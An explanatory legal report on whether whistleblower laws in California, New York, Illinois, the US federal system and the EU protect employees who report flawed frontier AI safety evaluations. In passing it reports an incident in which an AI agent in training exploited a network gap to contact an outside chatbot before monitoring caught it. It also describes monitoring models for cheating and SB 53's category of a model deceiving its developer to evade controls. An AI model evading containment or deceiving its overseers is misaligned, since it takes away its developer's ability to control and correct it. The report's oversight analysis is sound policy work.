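# Whistleblower Protection as a Legal Route for Exposing Flawed AI Safety Research

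## What internal safety research is and how whistleblower law works

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and do most of the research on whether those models are dangerous. Their staff test what a model can do, estimate what harm could follow, and use the results to decide whether to keep training the model, let employees use it or sell it. Outsiders mostly see the conclusions. When the research is wrong, because a test was too weak or because someone described a result misleadingly, the people who know are usually employees, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up.

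Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish people for making certain reports to certain recipients. Such punishment, which includes dismissal, demotion and lawsuits, is called retaliation, and a report that qualifies is called a protected disclosure. California passed such rules for frontier developers in 2025, members of Congress have proposed a federal version, and the European Union has a general directive that now covers its AI Act. It is unclear whether any of these protects an employee who reports that a safety study is wrong, because legislators wrote most whistleblower laws for reports of lawbreaking or physical danger, and a bad study may involve neither.

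### What the research consists of

The most familiar kind of internal safety research is the capability test, or evaluation, in which staff measure whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts models into tiers by the results. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers can't run that experiment for real, so they use proxy tasks, on which a certain score suggests that the model may have reached this threshold. Other companies work similarly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind,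 Meta and xAI.

Capability tests tend to underestimate models, because a tester who prompts a model badly or gives it poor tools will find it less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A finding can also change, as it did for OpenAI's Astra model. The company first thought that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattack skills under its own rules, and ran more tests. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

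In a risk assessment, staff use such results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be with safeguards running. OpenAI does this for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model; it describes its work on large-scale manipulation of people as exploratory. If the company accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This record is probably the most useful company document for an employee who later thinks the decision was a mistake.

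Alignment studies concern what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do if someone asked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's own studies. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of that document, gives the details. Before employees may use a new model in their daily work, the company tests it for particular failures, such as slipping past security restrictions. It also replays records of past work by Codex, its coding assistant, to measure how the new model tends to behave, and checks how easy the model is to monitor, since a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes out its intention to cheat.

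A safety case combines all of this into one argument. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports the company's definitions. A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model that bears on its safety, for example that the model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. It should come with its conditions, assumptions and limits. The safety case gathers the claims and explains why, together, they show that the company is managing the risk adequately. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long worked this way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is hard, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody planned.

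### Who sees it

At OpenAI, a model passes through three stages: research, where it runs in a sealed environment; internal deployment, where staff use it for real work; and external deployment, where customers use it. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must undergo a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so the alignment tests and any mistakes in them matter more.

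The people who judge the evidence are mostly insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so the company chooses whether to involve them. The same governance framework gives other employees no right to read the underlying results. Someone who runs an evaluation may therefore know that it was poor but not how much the final decision relied on it.

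Developers publish a system card with each model, which reports its capabilities and safety tests, and a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI also has third parties test its most capable models before release, and it discloses some incidents. In one, on 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee may propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

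California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, and requires all frontier developers to report serious incidents. An official reading these summaries and reports, rather than the raw test results, would have trouble noticing that a test had been too easy to pass.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, examines the California act through four questions that apply to any whistleblower law: who may report, what they may report, through which channel, and with what remedy. A whistleblower is entitled to the remedy only if the person, the information, and the channel all qualify.

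Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry but not contractors. This gap matters because, as LawAI notes, frontier developers often hire contractors to probe their models for weaknesses and run safety evaluations. New York's general law does cover contractors. The EU directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives. Protecting relatives makes sense in a place like the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

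Many whistleblower laws, including section 1102.5, protect only reports of a legal violation. Others also protect warnings about serious danger when nobody has broken a law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that US federal employees already have this broader protection, as do railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. They illustrate the gap with a hypothetical in which a routine evaluation reveals that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks once a user gets around its restrictions. The company, in a hurry to release the model, adds weak safeguards and misdescribes the test results in public. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain that the company would have broken any law, and so doubtful that an employee fired for telling a government agency could challenge the firing.

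Under either kind of law, a reporter usually needs only a reasonable belief, meaning good grounds at the time, even if the report later proves mistaken. This standard is generous for safety research, where findings are often probabilities, but unease alone is not enough. An evaluator who suspects that a test was too weak has a stronger claim to protection if a rerun gave a different result than if they have only a hunch.

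Whether a report is protected can depend on who receives it. According to LawAI, section 1102.5 covers reports to public agencies, including the police, and reports within the company to the employee's superiors or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists are not on that list. Most whistleblower laws limit protection for disclosures to the press, partly to prevent complaints from being used to pass trade secrets to competitors.

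A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue for damages and ask a court to order the employer to stop retaliating. Under some laws, once the worker shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove it would have dismissed the worker anyway. California can also fine the employer up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers no deterrent to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays people whose tips lead to successful cases. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion, according to Bullock and Arnold.

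All of these remedies go to the researcher, who gets money or a job back after winning a retaliation case. The judgment does not require the company to rerun the evaluation. Whether anyone corrects the safety claim depends on what the recipient of the report can and will do with it.

### What a protected disclosure is not

A leak is a release of information outside the channels that the law recognizes, usually to a reporter or on social media. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, covers reports inside the company and to appropriate government officials. On Bullock and Arnold's reading, it does not cover reports to the media or watchdog groups, so it would leave a leaker unprotected even if the information were accurate and important. European law protects disclosures to the public under certain conditions.

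A resignation letter can have more political effect than a complaint to an agency. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report by the news site Semafor that three senators began work on a bipartisan AI safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. But a public letter goes to no official recipient, and its author has already given up the job that the law would have protected. The threat to people who leave is more often a contract. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" and complained of broad confidentiality agreements.

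Incident reports come from the company and are mandatory. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty covers events, such as a theft of model weights that results in injury, but not flawed studies. A developer that fails to file a required report breaks the law, and an employee may report that violation as a whistleblower.

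Scientific disagreement is the hardest case to distinguish from wrongdoing. OpenAI writes that its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two competent evaluators can judge the same scores differently, and the one who is overruled has not witnessed wrongdoing. The dispute starts to matter legally when the company publishes something its own results contradict, or when the dissenter has good grounds to think the error creates a specific and serious danger. Much bad safety research probably never meets either condition, because a weak test that everyone involved believes in is legal in most places.

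### Third-party review

Third-party review is a planned examination of a developer's safety claims by people independent of the developer, with agreed access and a stated standard. Unlike whistleblowing, it does not depend on an employee becoming alarmed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organizations that are starting roughly this kind of work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like" access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts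 Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends whistleblower protection and third-party evaluation as separate instruments. Legislatures have found whistleblower protection easier to pass. It places little burden on companies, and Bullock and Arnold saw little chance in 2025 that the United States would soon make outside audits mandatory. CPO Magazine reports that Illinois has since required them for security safeguards, but in most places employees have or are gaining a right to speak, while companies have no duty to submit to outside review. This raises the question of whether protected disclosures can substitute for third-party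 review.

### The laws and bills

Federal proposals move slowly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable in mid-September for a vote on three other AI bills. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The statuses below are as of December 2026 unless an entry gives an earlier month.

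| Law or bill | Date | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | 1984, with later amendments | In force | Employers in California |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York and Illinois frontier AI laws | 2025 and 2026 | Passed | Developers of frontier models |
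| Dodd-Frank Act, whistleblower section (US) | 2010 | In force | Employers whose staff report securities violations to the SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Introduced 2025 | Bill (August 2026) | Would bind AI companies |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (US) | June 2026 | Draft (June 2026) | Would bind the states |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | 2019 | In force; covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Member states and, through their laws, public and private employers |
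| EU AI Act | 2024 | In force, with duties arriving in phases | Providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU, among others |

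## California's SB 53: reporting a catastrophic risk or a false safety statement

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds a chapter to the Business and Professions Code that sets out what frontier developers must publish and report about catastrophic risk. It also adds a chapter to the Labor Code that protects employees who report problems. Each duty in the first chapter creates a possible violation that an employee can report.

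Any employee who thinks a safety study is wrong may report that the company has broken the law, for example by misleading people about what the study found. A smaller group that SB 53 calls "covered employees" may also report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Any employee: reporting a violation

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protected people who reported lawbreaking long before SB 53. It did little for someone who doubted a safety study, because overstating a model's safety was probably legal in most cases. SB 53 made it illegal for a company to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or to fail to follow its own frontier AI framework.

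No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its frontier models pose or how it manages them. A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban is not limited to public statements, so it should cover a misleading summary that a company sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it may also apply when a company publishes an accurate safety test score but leaves out that its testers gave the model poor tools.

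The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a bad study is therefore exempt only if its belief was also reasonable. What managers knew at the time will probably matter most. If an evaluator had told them in writing that the test was too easy, and they published the result without a caveat, they would struggle to call the statement reasonable. The exemption probably covers the company if nobody noticed the flaw until after publication. An early internal objection can therefore turn what would have been a complaint about quality into a report of a violation.

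An employee who wrongly thinks the exemption doesn't apply can still be protected, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

A large developer must also comply with its framework, which must describe, among other things, how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties. If the company commits in its framework to a test before release and then skips it, any employee may report that.

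SB 53's weakness is that developers write their own safety commitments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (September 2025), a staff analysis of the bill, explains that the act sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do. A framework that lets the company make a "holistic judgment," as OpenAI's does, is hard to violate. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An employee who notices a departure from the published framework may therefore find that the company has already changed it but not yet published the new version.

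Employees may also report that required documents are missing. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can compare it with an employee's account.

Only the Attorney General can sue over these violations, for up to $1 million each. The penalty clause names only large developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk, though the lie is still illegal and employees may report it. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which companies the act binds, because that depends on how much computing power they used in training. In January 2026, LawAI counted xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known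 frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one.

Several provisions of section 1102.5 are useful to safety researchers. The section protects a disclosure even when making it is part of the employee's job (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Without that rule, a company could argue that an evaluator who reported a bad result to a manager was just doing routine work. The section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in a violation, such as an evaluator who won't sign a misleading summary. It covers people whom the employer only suspects of reporting, and it forbids a new employer to punish someone for a report made in an earlier job. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out whistleblowers' relatives, but section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by forbidding an employer to retaliate against an employee for being related to a whistleblower.

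Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. Evaluation logs and details of a model's training may well be trade secrets, so a company could argue that it fired an engineer for sending out the files, not for reporting the violation. SB 53's own whistleblower section has no such exclusion and protects covered employees who report either dangers or violations of the act, so they are probably better off relying on it.

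### Covered employees: reporting a danger that breaks no law

The second route covers dangers that the first one misses. *SB 53*, an April 2025 analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, records the argument for this route from the bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They argued that a safety hazard in an older industry usually violates some regulation, while AI was nearly unregulated.

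SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that, because of a catastrophic risk, the company's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". A flawed study does not meet this standard by itself. The employee has to connect the flaw to a danger, for example by explaining that the company is about to release a model because a weak test missed its ability to help make a pathogen.

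The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Among other requirements, the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in the value of a company's shares. The act sets no minimum probability beyond requiring that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a small chance of thousands of deaths could qualify.

LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk passes the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy says in a December 2025 San Francisco Public Press investigation that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove that the harm would reach the required level. That overstates the burden, since reasonable cause is enough. The threshold is also rarely an obstacle in research on biological weapons, because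 a working pathogen could easily harm more than 50 people. It matters more for risks whose scale is modest or hard to estimate, such as a model that commits extortion.

All of the harm must come from a single incident. LawAI points out that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times and still fall outside the definition. A chatbot that drove vulnerable users to suicide would probably fall outside it too, however many died.

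The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. On LawAI's reading, a cyberattack that a person directs is outside the definition, no matter how large it is. The act does not make clear whether an attack counts if a person picks the target and leaves the rest to the model, although this is roughly the ability that OpenAI reported for Astra. Large-scale manipulation of people is not on the list.

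Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute
- lawful activity of the federal government

The exclusion for public information will probably cause the most arguments about safety research. Many biological evaluations try to measure whether a model adds anything to what a novice could find online, so a company can answer a report by citing its own disputed test. The exclusion for federal activity matters for military work. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, and gives the atomic tests in Nevada as an example. The act also does not apply where it strictly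 conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The route for reporting catastrophic risk covers more models than the route for reporting misleading statements. The ban on misleading statements concerns frontier models, which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so an employee of a frontier developer may also report a danger from one of its smaller models.

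### Who is a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

1. theft of or tampering with model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, if it results in death, injury or property loss
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
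4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many people this includes. According to LawAI, a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team, or only those members who handle catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are covered, but says the courts may have to decide. Someone who runs biological or cyberattack evaluations should qualify on either reading. An engineer on a product team who happens to find a bad result might not, and would then have to show a violation of law.

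A covered employee may report a danger or a violation of the act before anyone is hurt. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he thought the protection applied before or after harm, and the text supports him. The newspaper reports that the act protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. This seems to confuse two parts of the law. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees are covered and doesn't limit what they may report.

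SB 53 does not cover contractors, though LawAI thinks one who works full-time for a single company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. According to the September committee analysis, outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to probe a model for weaknesses) also have no protection.

### Where a report may go

SB 53 allows a covered employee to report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report within the company first.

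The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI and Luskin both doubt that the term includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this makes little difference, since the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. The act's list of protected recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. An employee is still protected when reporting a violation of law to that office, because section 1102.5 covers any government agency, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

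Neither section explicitly protects someone who goes to a journalist or posts online, even if the danger is imminent.

The recipients have little power to act on a report that alleges only a danger. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. A report of a misleading statement is more useful to the Attorney General, who can sue over it. An evaluator with evidence of both a danger and a misleading statement should probably report both.

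Reports made outside the company are only partly confidential. LawAI criticizes the external channels for having no confidentiality requirement, but a covered employee may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the September committee analysis, hotline staff must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may still share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the employee's identity is not among the listed considerations.

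A large developer must give covered employees a reasonable process for reporting anonymously within the company. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and response with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in that report. This may be the most practical channel for a disputed evaluation because it brings the objection to the board, whose members might otherwise see only a favorable summary, and creates a record that the company knew of the problem.

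An employee may use the internal reporting process on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry could lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under SB 53. Anonymity may also be hard to keep, because only a few people will have seen a given test result and nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the reporter. The act doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could let its own lawyers run it, although their duty is to the company.

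Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by posting a notice at work and sending an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by giving every covered employee written notice once a year.

It is too early to tell how much anyone uses the law, as no figures appear to have been published by early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual report will give an incomplete count because it need not include reports that stay inside a company or that other employees make under section 1102.5.

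### What a punished employee can win

According to the National Law Review, only the Attorney General can enforce the transparency duties, but covered employees can themselves sue over retaliation. SB 53 makes such a case easier to win than an ordinary dismissal case. If a company fires an evaluator three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

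She can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could stop the dismissal while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. It could matter more than money to someone who wants a study corrected, because a dismissed evaluator loses access to the results and to the colleagues who could confirm them.

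The financial remedies are less certain. A court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin observes that the act does not specify damages, back pay or restored benefits, and she expects litigation over which remedies are available. LawAI assumes that a successful employee would receive damages. Luskin adds that California courts already let employees sue over firings that violate public policy, which may be a simpler claim for some AI employees. She also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which can move a dispute from open court to a private hearing.

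The $10,000 penalty that LawAI considers so small comes from section 1102.5 and goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. By its wording, it applies to violations of that section, so a company that punishes someone for reporting a danger that involves no legal violation may not have to pay it. Misleading the public about the same danger could cost a large developer $1 million.

Developers may not use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. The act has no clause on companies taking back an employee's shares, as the Public Press points out. A threat to do so might count as a contract that prevents disclosure, or as retaliation, but courts would have to decide.

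### What the Legislature cut

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The version of SB 53 that the Senate Judiciary Committee first considered was mostly a whistleblower bill. It would have let any employee of a developer report a "critical risk" or a false or misleading statement about how the company managed such risks. The committee received no timely opposition.

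By July, Wiener had added the transparency duties and the whistleblower section had grown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025) contains that draft and the committee's amendments to it. According to the Public Press, most of the narrowing came in amendments between 2 and 5 September, about a week before the committee's last hearing.

| | July 2025 draft, as the committee amended it | Enacted text |
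|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Employees, officers, board members, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger | Any catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
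| Cyberattacks | A model that conducts or assists in one | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Misleading statements | Banned | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Outside evaluators | Developers may not use contracts to stop them reporting to the authorities | No rule |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

The Legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It returned to the subject of audits a year later. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports new laws that set standards for third-party audits of AI technology.

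Some less noticed provisions cut from SB 53 before it was enacted bear directly on flawed research. The July draft would have required large developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. It would also have made them publish how long outside testers had with a model before release, and what limits the company had put on the testers' work or their freedom to discuss it. The committee's amendments would have required a company to tell the state when a model first crossed one of the company's dangerous-capability thresholds. An employee could have reported a violation of any of these duties without having to show that a study was misleading, which is much harder.

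It is unclear who asked for the September changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had warned that insiders might reveal proprietary information. He defended the narrower version as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets, and argued that if the law covered more people, more of them might use it unfairly.

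The trade groups that opposed the final bill wanted it to do even less. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that existing law already covered reports about AI and that one industry should not have its own whistleblower rules. They also called "specific and substantial danger" subjective, because researchers working on something new may disagree about what counts as a risk. This objection has some force for safety evaluations, since competent people do interpret the same scores differently. But the groups preferred to protect only reports of illegal conduct, which would have removed the second route entirely. Anthropic supported the bill, citing its "clear whistleblower protections" among its reasons.

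Wiener called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports about safety practices that break no law. The Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads had protected such reports for years and also covered contractors. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft and told the newspaper it was concerned that the bill had been narrowed. Luskin expects that the vague definitions will lead to endless litigation and that courts will dismiss many valid cases.

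The critics are right about contractors and outside evaluators, who lost the most, but their claim that the act is nearly useless to employees is less convincing. Internal safety researchers are the employees most likely to be covered, and the ban on misleading statements lets all other employees report statements that were probably legal before. For a flawed study, the good-faith exemption may be the most important of the September changes, because it excuses a company that reasonably believed its own bad research.

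### New York and Illinois

New York will rely on its existing general whistleblower law to protect AI employees, the Public Press reports, although an earlier version of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, contained its own protections for employees and contractors. The general law protects workers, including contractors, who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. An evaluator in New York could therefore report that a weak test might lead to a handful of deaths, while the same evaluator in California would need evidence of a violation.

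New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Attorney General Letitia James has already asked anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal conduct in AI development to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a local news report from 17 September. She named no company or investigation. Her appeal did not change whom the law protects from retaliation, so anonymity may be the main safeguard for workers the law does not cover. In November, James announced a unit that will enforce the new duties on developers (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026).

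Illinois, which passed its frontier AI law in 2026, also has a general Whistleblower Act. Since January 2025, that act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Like New York's statute, it sets no minimum number of victims.

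## Federal law and bills: reporting a substantial and specific danger

No federal whistleblower law covers AI companies as such, so most American AI employees lack protections like those in the New York and Illinois statutes. They have older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, mainly to catch fraud. A safety researcher can sometimes use these, but usually only by showing that the company deceived someone. Since 2025, a group of senators has been trying to pass a law that would protect warnings about the danger itself.

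### Safety claims that mislead investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, a violation of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. Congress passed the act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. An employee can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

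A safety claim can amount to securities fraud if it would matter to a reasonable investor and the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that it was misleading. A frontier developer's safety claims could easily matter to investors. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Investors would want to know if a company's published tests had understated a risk that could lead to such a withdrawal.

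Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe this model cannot help a novice make a pathogen". In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents used to sell shares, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A company that had run only one weak test might therefore mislead investors if it didn't say so. But the Court also gave an example in which six senior lawyers overruled a junior colleague's doubts, and said that leaving out those doubts would not make the opinion misleading. A lone dissenting evaluator is in much the same position as the junior lawyer.

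In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the rule against misleading statements to investors. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. An employee who knows about an unpublished bad result therefore needs to find a reassuring company statement that the result contradicts.

Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent Alphabet is listed, and at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It doesn't cover staff at a private developer, even one that has filed to go public, until the company's registration takes effect. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the act can also protect employees of a private firm that works for a listed company, which could help people at an outside testing firm.

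The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more useful to employees of private developers. Its ban on retaliation applies to any employer, and the rules against securities fraud also cover private companies that sell shares to investors or staff. But the employee must have reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. An evaluator who tells only her manager that the company is misleading its investors, and is fired the next day, has no claim under Dodd-Frank or, if her employer is private, under Sarbanes-Oxley.

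SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. It also covers private companies such as Monolith Resources, which the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The rule would apply to exit agreements like those OpenAI once used, but only to the extent that they discouraged people from talking to the SEC. It does not stop a company from restricting what former staff tell the public.

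### Federal contractors and trade secrets

Employees of federal contractors have protection much closer to what safety researchers need. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code bars contractors from punishing an employee for disclosing evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. A parallel statute covers defense contractors. These protections could matter a good deal for AI because in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

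The scope of this protection is uncertain. The statute requires most other kinds of report, such as those about mismanagement or lawbreaking, to relate to a federal contract or federal money. The provision on dangers has no such condition. Read literally, it would protect an OpenAI employee who reported a danger from a model that the government never bought. The company would argue that Congress was regulating government contracting and meant to cover only dangers that arise from it. The literal reading seems stronger, but an employee who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

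The employee may report to a member of Congress, an agency's inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the inspector general first, and can sue if the agency refuses relief or takes more than 210 days. There are exceptions for intelligence work. The Senate has also considered a bill, S. 874, that would cover reprisals ordered by a federal employee, according to the Congressional Record.

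The False Claims Act also protects employees and contractors who try to stop fraud against the government. It would cover an evaluator who reports that a company faked a test result to win a federal contract, but not one who reports an honest mistake.

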